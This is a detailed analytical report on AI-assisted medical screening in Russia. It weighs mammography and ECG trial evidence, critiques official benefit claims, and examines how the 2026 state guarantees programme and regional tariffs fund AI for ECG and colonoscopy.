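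*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and it did. News headlines that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstate this result.

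The gain in sensitivity is clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% with the usual method, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from calling back more healthy women. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers report these counts only descriptively because the numbers are small.

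The sensitivity figure calls for some caution because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers, which makes this less of a worry. The trial measured cancers rather than deaths, and it would take many more years to learn whether women live longer.

On balance this is a good result for AI, but it is weaker evidence for the Russian service, which uses different software and gives the highest-risk images to one doctor instead of two. A Dutch study is closer to Russian practice. Researchers re-read 42,000 old mammograms with one radiologist and AI in place of two radiologists and found equal or better accuracy, Kommersant reported in August 2025. However, the study used stored images, so its readings did not affect any woman's treatment.

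### Evidence from Russian clinics

Vasilev and colleagues followed Third Opinion's program in Moscow for nearly two and a half years, through six updates. They tested its accuracy on 100 mammograms, half of them from women with confirmed breast cancer, and then monitored how it worked on the mammograms that came in daily from the city's clinics.

The program failed its first two accuracy tests even though Roszdravnadzor had already registered it. Its developer had declared a specificity of 88%, but it reached only 70% in the first test. It passed on the third attempt. By the seventh test, its specificity was 91% and its sensitivity had risen from 84% to 88%. The test included only 50 women with cancer, so the rise in sensitivity amounts to two more cancers found, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 98%. The gain in specificity is larger and more convincing. The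 results strongly support retesting software after registration and after each major update.

When the program entered insured care in June 2023, the researchers compared its categories with those of ordinary radiologists on 547,909 mammograms over nine months. Serious disagreements occurred in about 8 of every 10,000. An expert who reviewed them agreed with the radiologist in roughly half the cases and with the software in about a third. The other mammograms got no such review, and a tumour that both the radiologist and the software missed would have counted as agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally measure patient outcomes. Four of the twelve authors work for the developer, though according to the paper they took no part in the analysis.

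A smaller trial from Sverdlovsk region suggests that AI could help most where screening is weak, and that even mediocre software could make a large difference there. Shevchenko and colleagues tested another program on the mammograms of 303 women at a town hospital, and an expert with 25 years' experience judged the results. The program reached a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 93.6%. The hospital's general radiologists, who do not specialise in the breast, agreed with it in only 36.8% of cases and overlooked abnormalities in 16.6%. Shevchenko and colleagues also report that in some regions a whole year of screening has found no breast cancer.

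This may help explain why official estimates of the benefit vary so widely. In June 2026 a Health Ministry research centre reported that AI could raise the detection of breast cancer by 63.4%, and by 47% at early stages. According to Mail.ru, the centre compared radiologists' initial readings of 677,600 mammograms from six regions, made without AI, with the results from Third Opinion's program. In November, Murashko told Vesti that AI nearly doubled the detection of breast disease.

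The official gain is 4.4%, 63.4% or nearly 100%, depending on the announcement. These figures may be compatible, because the Fund described cancers that clinics had found, the research centre described what AI could add, and the minister spoke of "diseases", which can include benign ones. A program that marks many harmless lumps will easily double the number of findings. The 4.4% figure is the closest to the Swedish replacement study's result, and 63.4% is more than twice the gain in MASAI. Before accepting the larger figures, one would want to know how many of the extra findings were confirmed by biopsy.

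The Fund could settle much of this with its own payment data. It could count the women diagnosed with cancer within two years of a clear AI-assisted mammogram and compare them with women whose mammograms two doctors had read.

### The chest figures

AI software for reading chest images had spread widely by the middle of 2026, mostly through Moscow's platform, which had handled 5.4 million examinations for other regions by August 2025. On 4 December, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said the platform reached 78 regions and more than 2,500 medical organisations, the television channel TVC reported. By July 2026 its total was more than 16 million examinations, including mammograms and brain scans, according to Vedomosti.

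There is less evidence that AI helps with chest images than with mammograms. Deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova said in July 2026 that AI had processed about 14 million X-ray examinations and helped identify almost 7 million cases of disease (Vorobyova, 2026, *AI Has Processed 14 Million X-ray Examinations in Russia*). That is about one case for every two examinations, too many for all of them to be serious diseases that nobody knew about, since most people screened are healthy.

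The 7 million figure could have innocent explanations. Some people were already ill when the doctor sent them for an X-ray, and one image can contain several findings, such as an old rib fracture and a slightly enlarged heart. If so, the figure mostly counts things the software marked and is a poor guide to how many patients got a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. For tuberculosis or lung cancer, useful figures would be the number of confirmed new cases per 1,000 people, with and without AI, and the number of healthy people sent for a needless CT scan.

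Breast screening results do not show how well AI reads chest images. A program that outlines calcifications well on a mammogram may be poor at spotting a small tumour behind a rib. Russia's rules also differ for the two kinds of image, because the two-reader requirement that makes AI so attractive in mammography applies only to breast screening.

In October 2026 the ministry went further and said that clinics using AI had death rates up to 40% lower than clinics without it. Vedomosti reports that Murashko called the first data preliminary and advised caution. Caution is justified because hospitals that adopt AI early are likely to be larger and better staffed, so patients would do better there even without the software. A 40% reduction in deaths would also be extraordinary for a tool that helps doctors read images.

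### Can AI rule out a missed tumour?

Murashko had been less careful in June, when he visited clinics in North Ossetia. The minister said that AI improves diagnosis and practically rules out the risk of missing a malignant tumour, according to RIA Novosti. He was discussing screening, with mammography in the health check-up as the example.

The most generous interpretation is that a doctor with AI will seldom overlook a tumour that is plainly visible on the image. Software does not get tired, and its errors are partly different from a doctor's, so the two together should miss less than the doctor alone. The MASAI trial supports this last point, as the share of cancers that screening failed to find fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%.

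Screening still did not find 19.5% of cancers, nearly one in five, in a well-run programme where two radiologists read the riskiest images. Not all of these were mistakes, because some tumours grow quickly and were not yet visible at screening. A woman who hears that AI practically rules out a missed tumour is unlikely to make that distinction, and she may ignore a lump that appears six months later. In the Moscow test, where all 50 cancers were known, the updated program alone failed to flag about 6.

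Pamova, Vasilev and Bobrovskaya (2025) reduced misses further, with AI as the first reader in Moscow. Their method of setting the warning threshold raised sensitivity to as much as 99%, compared with at most 72% for the standard method, but specificity dropped as low as 48%. On paper, that sensitivity comes closest to the minister's claim. But at 48% specificity the software flags 520 of every 1,000 healthy women, so the radiologist, who has to look at all the images anyway, learns very little from a flag.

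Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour completely, and AI software cannot mark a tumour that does not appear in the image, whatever threshold it uses. Sergei Prokopenko, a radiologist at the Herzen cancer institute in Moscow, said in October 2026 that screening mammography detects 80 to 85% of cancers in women in their forties and up to 90% in women over 50, according to pln-pskov.ru. By his figures, better imaging, such as X-rays taken from many angles, raises the detection rate to 94 or 95%.

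Andrei Kaprin, the ministry's chief oncologist, takes nearly the opposite view to the minister. He told Kommersant that relying too heavily on AI, without analysing the whole picture, can cause doctors to miss significant findings. His view fits the evidence better, particularly in a system that has just removed the second doctor.

Prokopenko put breast screening coverage in Russia at about 45%, compared with 72% in the United States and 80% in the Netherlands. Most missed tumours in Russia may therefore be due to low coverage rather than reading errors. If clinics used the radiologists' time that AI saves to screen more women, they could well find more cancers than by reading the existing mammograms slightly better.

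## How the 2026 health guarantees pay for AI in ECG and colonoscopy

The Russian government added ECG and colonoscopy to the Programme of State Guarantees in a passage about costs. Decree 2188 of 29 December 2025 approves the Programme for 2026, and section VI explains what the average cost norms include. Officials who set the norms for OMS care took account of spending on decision-support systems. The passage defines these as registered medical devices that use AI. It lists the following uses:

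- mammography, chest X-ray or fluorography, and chest CT
- ECG and colonoscopy
- visits to a preventive-medicine doctor
- appointments with a general physician, whether for prevention, for regular follow-up of a chronic illness, or for diagnosis and treatment
- counselling on risk factors, individually or in a group

The Russian text mentions ECG and colonoscopy in only two words. The passage sets no accuracy standard for the software and does not specify which diseases it should look for. The examinations need software that reads an image or a signal, while the appointments probably need programs like Webiomed, which search a patient's record for risks.

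### What changed from 2025

The Programme for 2025, which the government approved in Decree 1940 of 27 December 2024, has a shorter version of the same passage.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Mammography, chest X-ray or fluorography, chest CT | The same |
| Other examinations | None | ECG, colonoscopy |
| Appointments and counselling | None | Preventive-medicine doctors, general physicians, risk-factor counselling |
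| Tied to the check-up rules | Yes | No |
| Only where the region provides the care | Yes | No |
| Remote monitoring | None | Systems that collect blood pressure and glucose readings |

The government also dropped two conditions, which may matter as much as the better-publicized additions. In 2025 the norms allowed for AI in line with the Health Ministry's rules for preventive examinations and check-ups. Without that condition, the provision can also apply to people who see a doctor because they feel ill.

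The other condition limited the allowance to regions that provided "the corresponding medical care". Every region takes chest X-rays, so this condition would have been pointless unless it meant X-rays read with AI. If so, the 2025 norms allowed for AI only where a region used it, while the 2026 norms allow for it everywhere, including in regions where no clinic has software for ECGs. Regions that don't yet use AI therefore have some money to start, whether or not they ever do.

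### Tests for people who are already ill

RBC reported that, in the February 2026 article, Murashko tied the cost of AI software to preventive examinations and check-ups. This could reasonably be read to mean that the scheme did not cover an ECG for a patient with chest pain or a colonoscopy for a patient with bleeding.

Decree 2188, however, does not limit ECG and colonoscopy to healthy people, and its list includes a general physician's appointment for diagnosis and treatment, which is by definition for someone with a complaint. The broader reading is better because the decree, unlike the article, is law. Murashko may have been describing the scheme's main use rather than its limits, or may have had the 2025 wording in mind.

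A clinic's income still depends on why the patient needs the test. The table uses the 2026 national cost norms and the payment methods in Stavropol's 2026 tariff agreement.

| Test | What the clinic receives | National cost norm, roubles |
|---|---|---|
| ECG in a health check-up | A price for the whole check-up | 3,123 |
| ECG at a follow-up visit for heart or vascular disease | A price for the whole visit | 3,680.7 |
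| ECG for new symptoms | Usually part of the fixed sum per registered person | 2,064.7 per episode of illness |
| Outpatient colonoscopy | A price for the examination | 1,360.2, the average for all endoscopies |

If a patient has the colonoscopy in a day hospital, for example because of the anaesthetic, the clinic normally receives a price for the completed case, and the endoscopy norm is a poor guide to that price.

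The table may explain the minister's emphasis on check-ups. A region can raise the price of a check-up to allow for software, and the clinic then earns the extra money on each one. To allow for software in an ECG that a doctor orders because of palpitations, the region would have to raise the sum it pays for every registered person, including those who never have an ECG.

Heart patients under regular follow-up get less attention in the official statements, although the passage includes their appointments. ECG software could suit this group well, because disease is common among them, so a larger share of the warnings would be correct.

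The Programme plans 0.44 check-ups and 0.26 preventive examinations per insured person. Together with Balanin's figure of 102 million people for 2026, that implies about 146 million insured people and 64 million check-ups. The plan for diagnostic endoscopy comes to about 5.2 million examinations, including those of the stomach as well as the bowel.

### Clinics may use AI but do not have to

The passage includes AI in the cost norms but does not require clinics to install the software or doctors to look at its findings. It also gives patients no right to an AI reading.

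Patients have a right to a timely test. Under Decree 2188, a clinic must carry out an ordinary diagnostic test within 14 working days of a doctor ordering it, or within 7 if the doctor suspects cancer or cardiovascular disease. A patient who waits two months for a colonoscopy can complain to the insurer that the clinic broke the rules, but the AI passage gives no grounds for complaint if the doctor examined the bowel without AI software.

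Regions also face other pressure to use AI. In April 2026 President Vladimir Putin told the government and the regions to promote it in medicine (www1.ru, 2026), and the Health Ministry's quota for the year is five products per region. But a region can meet the quota with five programs that read scans, without adding AI to ECG or colonoscopy. This is probably the easiest way to comply, given the products on the register.

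The government could have tied payment much more closely to the use of AI. For health centres, which estimate people's "biological age" and look for early signs of ageing, the same Programme requires tariff agreements to set different prices according to the stage of the examination and the number of tests, and the Fund must check that regions have set them. The AI passage has no such rule, so a region may pay the same price for a check-up with AI as for one without it.

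### No separate sum for AI

The price list in Appendix 2 to the Programme has one line for a check-up and one for a diagnostic endoscopy. It has no line for AI, and its notes do not mention AI. It is therefore impossible to tell from the decree how much of the 3,123 roubles for a check-up is for software.

Telemedicine providers, unlike AI developers, can see what the state expects to pay. Murashko announced separate cost norms for remote consultations in the same article, and the list gives them as 379.9 roubles for a consultation between two medical workers and 336.3 roubles for one with a patient.

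The two decrees give a rough idea of how much the wider use of AI adds to spending. Decree 1940 had planned 2026 OMS spending of 22,733.3 roubles per insured person at non-federal clinics. A year later the government raised this to 22,924.3 roubles, an increase of 191 roubles, or 0.8%. That increase had to cover the wider use of AI along with every other change in costs, so AI probably accounts for only a small part of it. The 191 roubles is not a strict upper limit, because officials could have cut other spending to make room for AI.

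The plans for later years do not suggest a growing share for AI either. The norms for check-ups and endoscopy rise by 7.2% in 2027 and 6.6% in 2028, as does the norm for magnetic resonance imaging, which is not on the AI list. Officials seem to have applied the same rate of price growth to all three.

If software made up 1% of the cost of a check-up, or about 31 roubles, the total for 64 million check-ups would be about 2 billion roubles a year. That is about twice what public buyers spent on medical AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. The 1% is an assumption, and developers would receive the money only if clinics or regions bought their products.

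### From the national norm to the clinic

Volgograd's regional assembly passed its 2026 programme as a law on 25 December 2025. On the same day, Stavropol's government adopted its programme by resolution, and the region concluded its tariff agreement.

The two regions finished this work four days before the federal government issued Decree 2188. The Stavropol agreement cites Decree 1940, a version of the Programme that does not include AI for ECG or colonoscopy, as its federal basis. Regional officials had probably seen a draft of the new Programme, and regions can amend their agreements during the year. Still, given the timing, the tariffs in force in January 2026 may not have included money for the two new uses.

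The approved cost of a regional OMS programme also may not exceed the amount provided in the region's law on its OMS fund. So if Stavropol raised the price of check-ups to pay for ECG software, it would have less for other care unless it added more of its own money.

In Stavropol, the fixed sum per registered person doesn't cover check-ups or endoscopies. Clinics bill for each one, at a price that depends on the clinic's level, which distinguishes, for instance, a small district hospital from a large regional one. A single payment for each check-up has to cover the nurse, the doctor, the laboratory, the electrodes and any software.

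If the price is the same with and without AI, a clinic that buys no software keeps the money and can spend it on wages or reagents, which may be sensible if it is short of nurses. But the state could then pay for AI in its planning figures for years without many patients nationwide getting an AI reading.

A separate tariff, like Moscow's for mammograms, would tie the clinic's income to its use of the software. Mammography was an unusually easy case, however, because the software replaced a second radiologist. Normally only one doctor reads an ECG or performs a colonoscopy, so the software replaces nobody, and its price is an extra cost unless it saves that doctor's time.

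### From the clinic to the software company

The law on compulsory insurance determines what clinics may spend OMS money on. The list in the Stavropol agreement includes wages, medicines, supplies, utilities, rent, and software and other services. A clinic can therefore pay an AI developer out of what it earns from check-ups and endoscopies, without a special grant.

Equipment is harder to fund because the agreement limits the price of each item a clinic can buy. The limit is 400,000 roubles, or 1 million roubles for medical devices used in tests and procedures if the clinic has no OMS debts more than three months overdue. These limits favour developers who charge by the examination or by the year. ECG software suits this arrangement because the clinic can send the recording to a server and get the result back. Colonoscopy software has to keep up with live video and may need its own computer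 beside the endoscope. If the developer sells the computer and the program as one device for more than 1 million roubles, the clinic will need money from the region or another source.

The agreement bars spending OMS money on devices that patients with high blood pressure or diabetes use in remote monitoring, and on "the use of decision-support systems". The second ban most likely covers only software that helps doctors follow patients at home, because the sentence is about remote monitoring and a parallel passage in Decree 2188 lets regional budgets pay for both the devices and the software in that setting. A ban on paying for any AI would also contradict the federal norms, which count AI in ECGs and scans as an OMS expense. It would help if Stavropol clarified the wording, because it could be read out of context as a ban on all AI, and a clinic that spends OMS money on the wrong thing can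 get into trouble with the regional fund.

A region can also buy one licence for all its clinics out of its own budget. This would probably get a better price, and a small rural clinic would not have to negotiate with a developer. But the regional budget would then pay for the software while the clinics received whatever allowance for it was in their tariffs.

### An estimate for a clinic in Stavropol

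Take a clinic in Stavropol Territory with 50,000 registered people. The following figures are estimates and not the region's actual tariffs. They assume that:

- the clinic does as many check-ups and endoscopies per person as the national plan provides for
- it receives the national cost norm multiplied by 1.002, the coefficient the agreement applies to the whole territory
- four out of five check-ups include an ECG, and a third of the endoscopies are colonoscopies
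- a developer charges 20 roubles per ECG, and 500,000 roubles a year for colonoscopy software in one room

The last two assumptions are invented. The second is reasonable for Stavropol, where average outpatient funding is 8,621.77 roubles. Multiplying the national norms by the planned volumes gives almost the same figure, about 8,632 roubles per insured person.

| | Check-ups with ECG | Colonoscopies |
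|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 22,000 check-ups, 17,600 ECGs | 590 |
| Payment for each | 3,129 roubles | 1,363 roubles |
| Income a year | 68.8 million roubles | 804,000 roubles |
| Software bill a year | 352,000 roubles | 500,000 roubles |
| Software cost for each | 16 roubles per check-up | 847 roubles per colonoscopy |
| Share of income | 0.5% | 62% |

At these prices the clinic could easily afford the ECG software, since 16 roubles is a tiny part of what it receives for a check-up. The colonoscopy software would take most of what the clinic is paid for colonoscopies. The real share would probably be lower, because a colonoscopy takes longer than a stomach examination and should be priced above the average for all endoscopies. Even if its price were twice that average, the software would take 31% of it.

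The difference is due to the number of patients. Under the same licence, a large endoscopy centre doing 3,000 colonoscopies a year would pay 167 roubles for each, or about 12% of the average payment. Charging per examination would also solve the problem for the small clinic. If regions leave the decision to clinics, AI is therefore likely to spread quickly in ECG and to reach colonoscopy mainly in big hospitals.

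### What happens after a warning

Following up the software's findings may cost more than the software itself. With a specificity of 95%, the ECG program would raise about 880 false alarms a year at the Stavropol clinic. If the doctor ordered a heart ultrasound for each one, at the national norm of 741.8 roubles, the scans would cost roughly 650,000 roubles, nearly twice the software bill. They would also use about 14% of the heart and vascular ultrasound scans that the national plan provides for a population of that size.

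This is a pessimistic case, because doctors will dismiss some warnings after looking at the trace and would have sent some of the same people for a scan anyway. But each clinic has only its planned volume of scans. The regional fund can pay for care above the plan from its reserve but does not have to. Without more scans, false alarms would lengthen the wait for patients who need one, even though Balanin presented the measure in July as a way to speed up diagnosis.

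In colonoscopy, much of the extra cost would come from the pathology laboratory. When a doctor removes a growth, a pathologist examines the tissue for cancer. The national norm for that examination is 2,637.1 roubles, almost twice the norm for the endoscopy itself. Software that led doctors to remove more harmless growths would add to this cost without helping patients. If it led them to remove growths that would otherwise have become cancer, the savings could easily exceed the cost of the extra examinations, because the average hospital stay for cancer costs OMS 107,316.3 roubles, about as much as 40 examinations.

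## How AI reads an ECG and what trials have found

Automatic ECG reading is much older than the AI that the 2026 Programme allows for. Researchers first used a computer to interpret an ECG in 1960, and many of today's machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. A clinic that buys AI software may therefore be replacing an older program, and needs to know whether the new one makes fewer mistakes.

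### Rule-based programs and their errors

The older programs apply rules that engineers and cardiologists wrote by hand. On a normal trace, each heartbeat has a small bump (the P wave) as the electrical signal crosses the upper chambers, a tall spike as it crosses the lower ones, and a second bump (the T wave) as the lower chambers recover. The program finds where each wave begins and ends, measures its height and the gaps between waves, and compares the results with fixed criteria. If it finds no P waves and the spikes come at irregular intervals, it prints "atrial fibrillation", a rhythm disorder in which the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting. Clots that form there can cause a stroke.

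Errors in the first measurements carry through the rest of an automated ECG reading, and P waves are so low that even experts sometimes struggle to find them. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, examined 50,000 consecutive ECGs from Japanese health check-ups and found that the machine had misread 1,108 of them, or 2.2%. The most common mistake, at 29%, was a false diagnosis of a heart attack. In one case, a healthy 37-year-old man had an ECG at an employment check-up, and the printout showed a diagnosis of acute infarction. According to Katoh and colleagues, makers sometimes set the criteria too broadly because they fear missing something serious. The programs also miss disease. One misread a 71-year-old man's atrial fibrillation as a milder disturbance, and he was told to come back in a year.

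A Polish study, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), found far more errors. It recorded ECGs from 526 adults with heart complaints, and about 39% of the automatic readings were wrong. The rate was 46% in people aged 60 and over and 32% in younger people. The two studies used different machines and probably different standards, but much of the gap must come from differences between the patients. Most ECGs at a check-up are normal, so a program can be right 98% of the time and still do badly on the abnormal ones.

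Doctors are supposed to catch these mistakes but sometimes miss them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software in Swedish primary care diagnosed atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the 89 errors, and 12 patients were given unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors* reports that doctors become more accurate when the automatic reading is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

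### From voltage to warning

Developers train a neural network on recordings labelled with the correct answer. The network learns which patterns go with which answer, so developers don't have to write the criteria by hand.

Much of the early work came from Minas Gerais, a Brazilian state whose telehealth network reads ECGs for public clinics. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, used more than 2 million of its labelled recordings. A later model, which Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues describe in *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, picks out normal ECGs so that cardiologists can spend their time on the others. It works roughly like this:

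1. The input is the electrical signal itself. A standard ECG has 12 leads, which are views of the heart's activity from different directions, but the model uses only eight, because the other four can be calculated from them. With 4,096 measurements per lead at 400 a second, it takes in 32,768 numbers covering about ten seconds.
2. Layers of filters process these numbers. Early layers typically respond to short shapes, such as a spike, and later ones to combinations of shapes over several beats. The last layer produces a single score, z.
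3. A formula called a sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88.
4. During training, the computer compares p with the cardiologist's label and calculates a penalty. The usual penalty is −ln(p) if the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "no". For p = 0.88 that is about 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.1 when it does not. The computer then adjusts the filters slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeats this over millions of recordings.
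5. Once training is over, the developers choose a threshold. If p is above it, the software reports the finding.

The Brazilian team trained the model on 81% of 2.9 million ECGs and used the rest to check progress. It then ran the model on 10,369 new ECGs in the network's daily work, without showing the results to the cardiologists. The team tested two thresholds, one of which was meant to make at least 95% of the "normal" results correct.

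If p is 0.3, that means a 30% chance of disease only if the developers have calibrated the program, meaning they have checked its outputs against patients like those the clinic sees. Accuracy figures can mislead when a condition is rare. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes a set of 2.2 million ECGs from Minas Gerais in which only 1.8% had a label for atrial fibrillation, so a program that never diagnosed it would be right 98.2% of the time.

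Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is a fair way to compare models on the same patients, but a clinic can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold score at which the software flags a patient.

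### Foundation models

ECG labels are expensive because a specialist has to provide them. *PACE-ECG* (2026) gives this as a reason for the recent interest in foundation models, which developers first train on large archives of unlabelled ECGs and then adapt to a specific task with far fewer labels. A common method is to hide part of a recording and train the network to fill the gap. *FOUND-AF* (2026) explains that the model ST-MEM reconstructs the hidden signal, while ECG-JEPA predicts a compressed description of it. To do either well, a network has to learn the normal pattern of a heartbeat.

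The term "foundation model" also covers some models trained with labels. ECGFounder, for example, was trained on 10.77 million labeled ECGs from 1.82 million patients, according to *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026).

Making ECG models bigger has not clearly improved them, although it has generally improved language models. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) cites a model with 3.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that matches or beats others more than 20 times its size. A model this small should run on an ordinary office computer, and a Russian developer could build one without a large data centre. The developer would likely find it harder to get accurately labelled ECGs than enough computing power.

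### What a cardiologist can see and what nobody can

Some ECG software identifies conditions that a cardiologist could see on the same trace, such as atrial fibrillation or a heart attack. Other software estimates whether a patient has a weakly pumping heart or will develop atrial fibrillation in a few years, which no cardiologist can reliably tell from the trace.

For disorders visible on the ECG, the training labels come from cardiologists' readings, so the software can at best learn to agree with good cardiologists. For a weak heart, developers pair each ECG with an ultrasound scan of the same patient. The scan measures the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left lower chamber pumps out with each beat. In the trials described below, 50% or less counts as low. For future atrial fibrillation, developers pair a normal-looking ECG with the patient's later medical history.

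If the software reports atrial fibrillation, the doctor can look at the trace and disagree. If it reports a probable weak heart, there is usually nothing on the trace to check, so the doctor has to order a scan, look for other signs or ignore the warning. The assurance that the doctor always makes the final decision is therefore weaker in the second case.

The evidence is stronger for disorders that are visible on an ECG. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 studies published up to May 2026. It found the best support for detecting rhythm disorders, above all atrial fibrillation, and judged screening for structural disease promising but less mature. Models did very well on public test datasets. Their results on large groups of real patients were more modest but more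 credible. Many studies had not tested the software at another hospital or did not make clear that they had kept training and test data separate.

Even so, an ECG contains an impressive amount of hidden information. In a study of nearly 1.08 million ECGs, Ibrahim Karabayir and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting an ejection fraction below 40%, according to HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026). The AUROC was 0.81 for an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%. The software is therefore better at finding the weakest hearts than the early disease that screening is supposed to catch.

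Most such studies also use patients who had an ultrasound scan anyway. Researchers tested a version of EchoNext, an American model for several structural heart diseases, on 45,878 patients from another hospital database. Half had their scan within two days of the ECG. In *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, Isleyen and Bulut (2026) question how far results from people already referred for a scan can guide the model's intended use. Results from patients whose doctors have just ordered a heart scan are a poor guide to how a model would perform for a 42-year-old at a routine check-up.

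### Trials of warnings about a weak heart

EAGLE was the first large randomised trial to put such software into ordinary care. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams either to receive AI results for their patients' ECGs or to work as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure.

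When the software flagged a patient, the doctor received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for skipping it got a reminder. Within 90 days, doctors with AI had diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it, a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

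The software flagged 6% of patients. Doctors with AI ordered scans for about half of the flagged patients and diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of the whole flagged group, or roughly 39% of those scanned. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged patients who actually had the condition, probably lies between 19.5% and 39%, because some unscanned patients must have had it too, but doctors presumably scanned the likelier cases.

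*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital who were not under a cardiologist's care. Warnings raised the rate of new diagnoses within 30 days from 1.1% to 1.5%. Doctors did not order more scans, but they used them better. Among flagged patients who had a scan, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% when doctors had not seen the warning. Deaths within 30 days were almost the same, 4.3% with AI and 4.5% without.

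*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. AI raised the number of new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people tested. The review rates the certainty of this result as high in its text but low in its table, partly because doctors knew who was getting the AI results and because the trials differed in their definitions. For Russia the lower rating seems wiser, since none of the three trials took place at health check-ups.

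*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a May 2026 review, concludes that randomised trials have shown earlier detection but no fall in deaths or hospital stays for heart failure, and no increase in recommended treatment. It therefore advises against widespread use for now. Its summary fairly reflects the trials of screening for structural disease, but those trials were too short to detect such benefits and were not designed to do so. Two more trials of AI screening for a low ejection fraction had not reported results by September 2026.

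### Trials in hospital emergencies

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of a different kind of warning. The software estimated from the ECG how likely a hospital patient was to die and alerted the doctor if the risk was high. The trial covered 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors, who received these warnings for only one of the two groups of patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, against 4.3% in the other, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients.

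Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the warnings helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The data are consistent with a reduction in the risk of death of anywhere from 1% to 30%. Patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care when their doctors got a warning, which is a plausible explanation for the benefit, though the researchers say they have not fully established how the warnings saved lives. In a secondary result that looks too large, deaths from heart disease among the high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. This twelvefold difference is probably due in part to the small number of such deaths.

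Speed matters most in a heart attack. In a trial included in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI alerts cut the time between a patient's arrival and the opening of the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. This is good evidence for Balanin's claim that AI can speed up diagnosis, at least in emergency departments.

In a hospital, a doctor can move a patient to intensive care within minutes of a warning, but a patient at a Russian health check-up goes home and waits for a scan. Few people of working age would die within 90 days even without a warning.

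Doctors also have to keep using the tool. The British TRICORDER trial gave general practices a stethoscope with AI that looks for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. It is one of the largest trials of heart AI in primary care, with 205 practices and more than 1.5 million registered patients, though it did not use a standard 12-lead ECG. According to NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*, practices with the device found heart failure at about the same rate as practices without it. Patients whom doctors examined with it got more diagnoses, but doctors had probably chosen people they were already worried about. Many practices used it less over time because it added steps and did not connect well with their record systems.

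### The arithmetic of a check-up

Suppose 100,000 people have an ECG at a check-up and 2% of them, or 2,000, have a weak heart without knowing it. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 1,800 of the 2,000. It also flags 10% of the other 98,000, which is 9,800 people. Doctors receive 11,600 warnings, and about 16% of them are correct (the positive predictive value).

The table shows how this changes with the population and the software. The last two rows use the sensitivity and specificity of real programs, taken from the Taiwanese hospital trial and a study in Kenya that ICT&health describes in *AI-ECG Can Detect the Risk of Heart Failure at an Early Stage*.

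| Sensitivity / specificity | Share of people who are ill | Ill people flagged | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 2% | 1,800 | 200 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 90% / 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 90% / 90% | 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 72.4% / 89.1% (Taiwan) | 2% | 1,448 | 552 | 10,682 | 12% |
| 95.6% / 79.4% (Kenya) | 2% | 1,912 | 88 | 20,188 | 9% |

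In the Kenyan data, the software was very good at ruling disease out, but 14.1% of the patients who had both tests had a weak heart. In a population where only 2% did, the same software would flag more than a fifth of people, and ten out of eleven warnings would be false.

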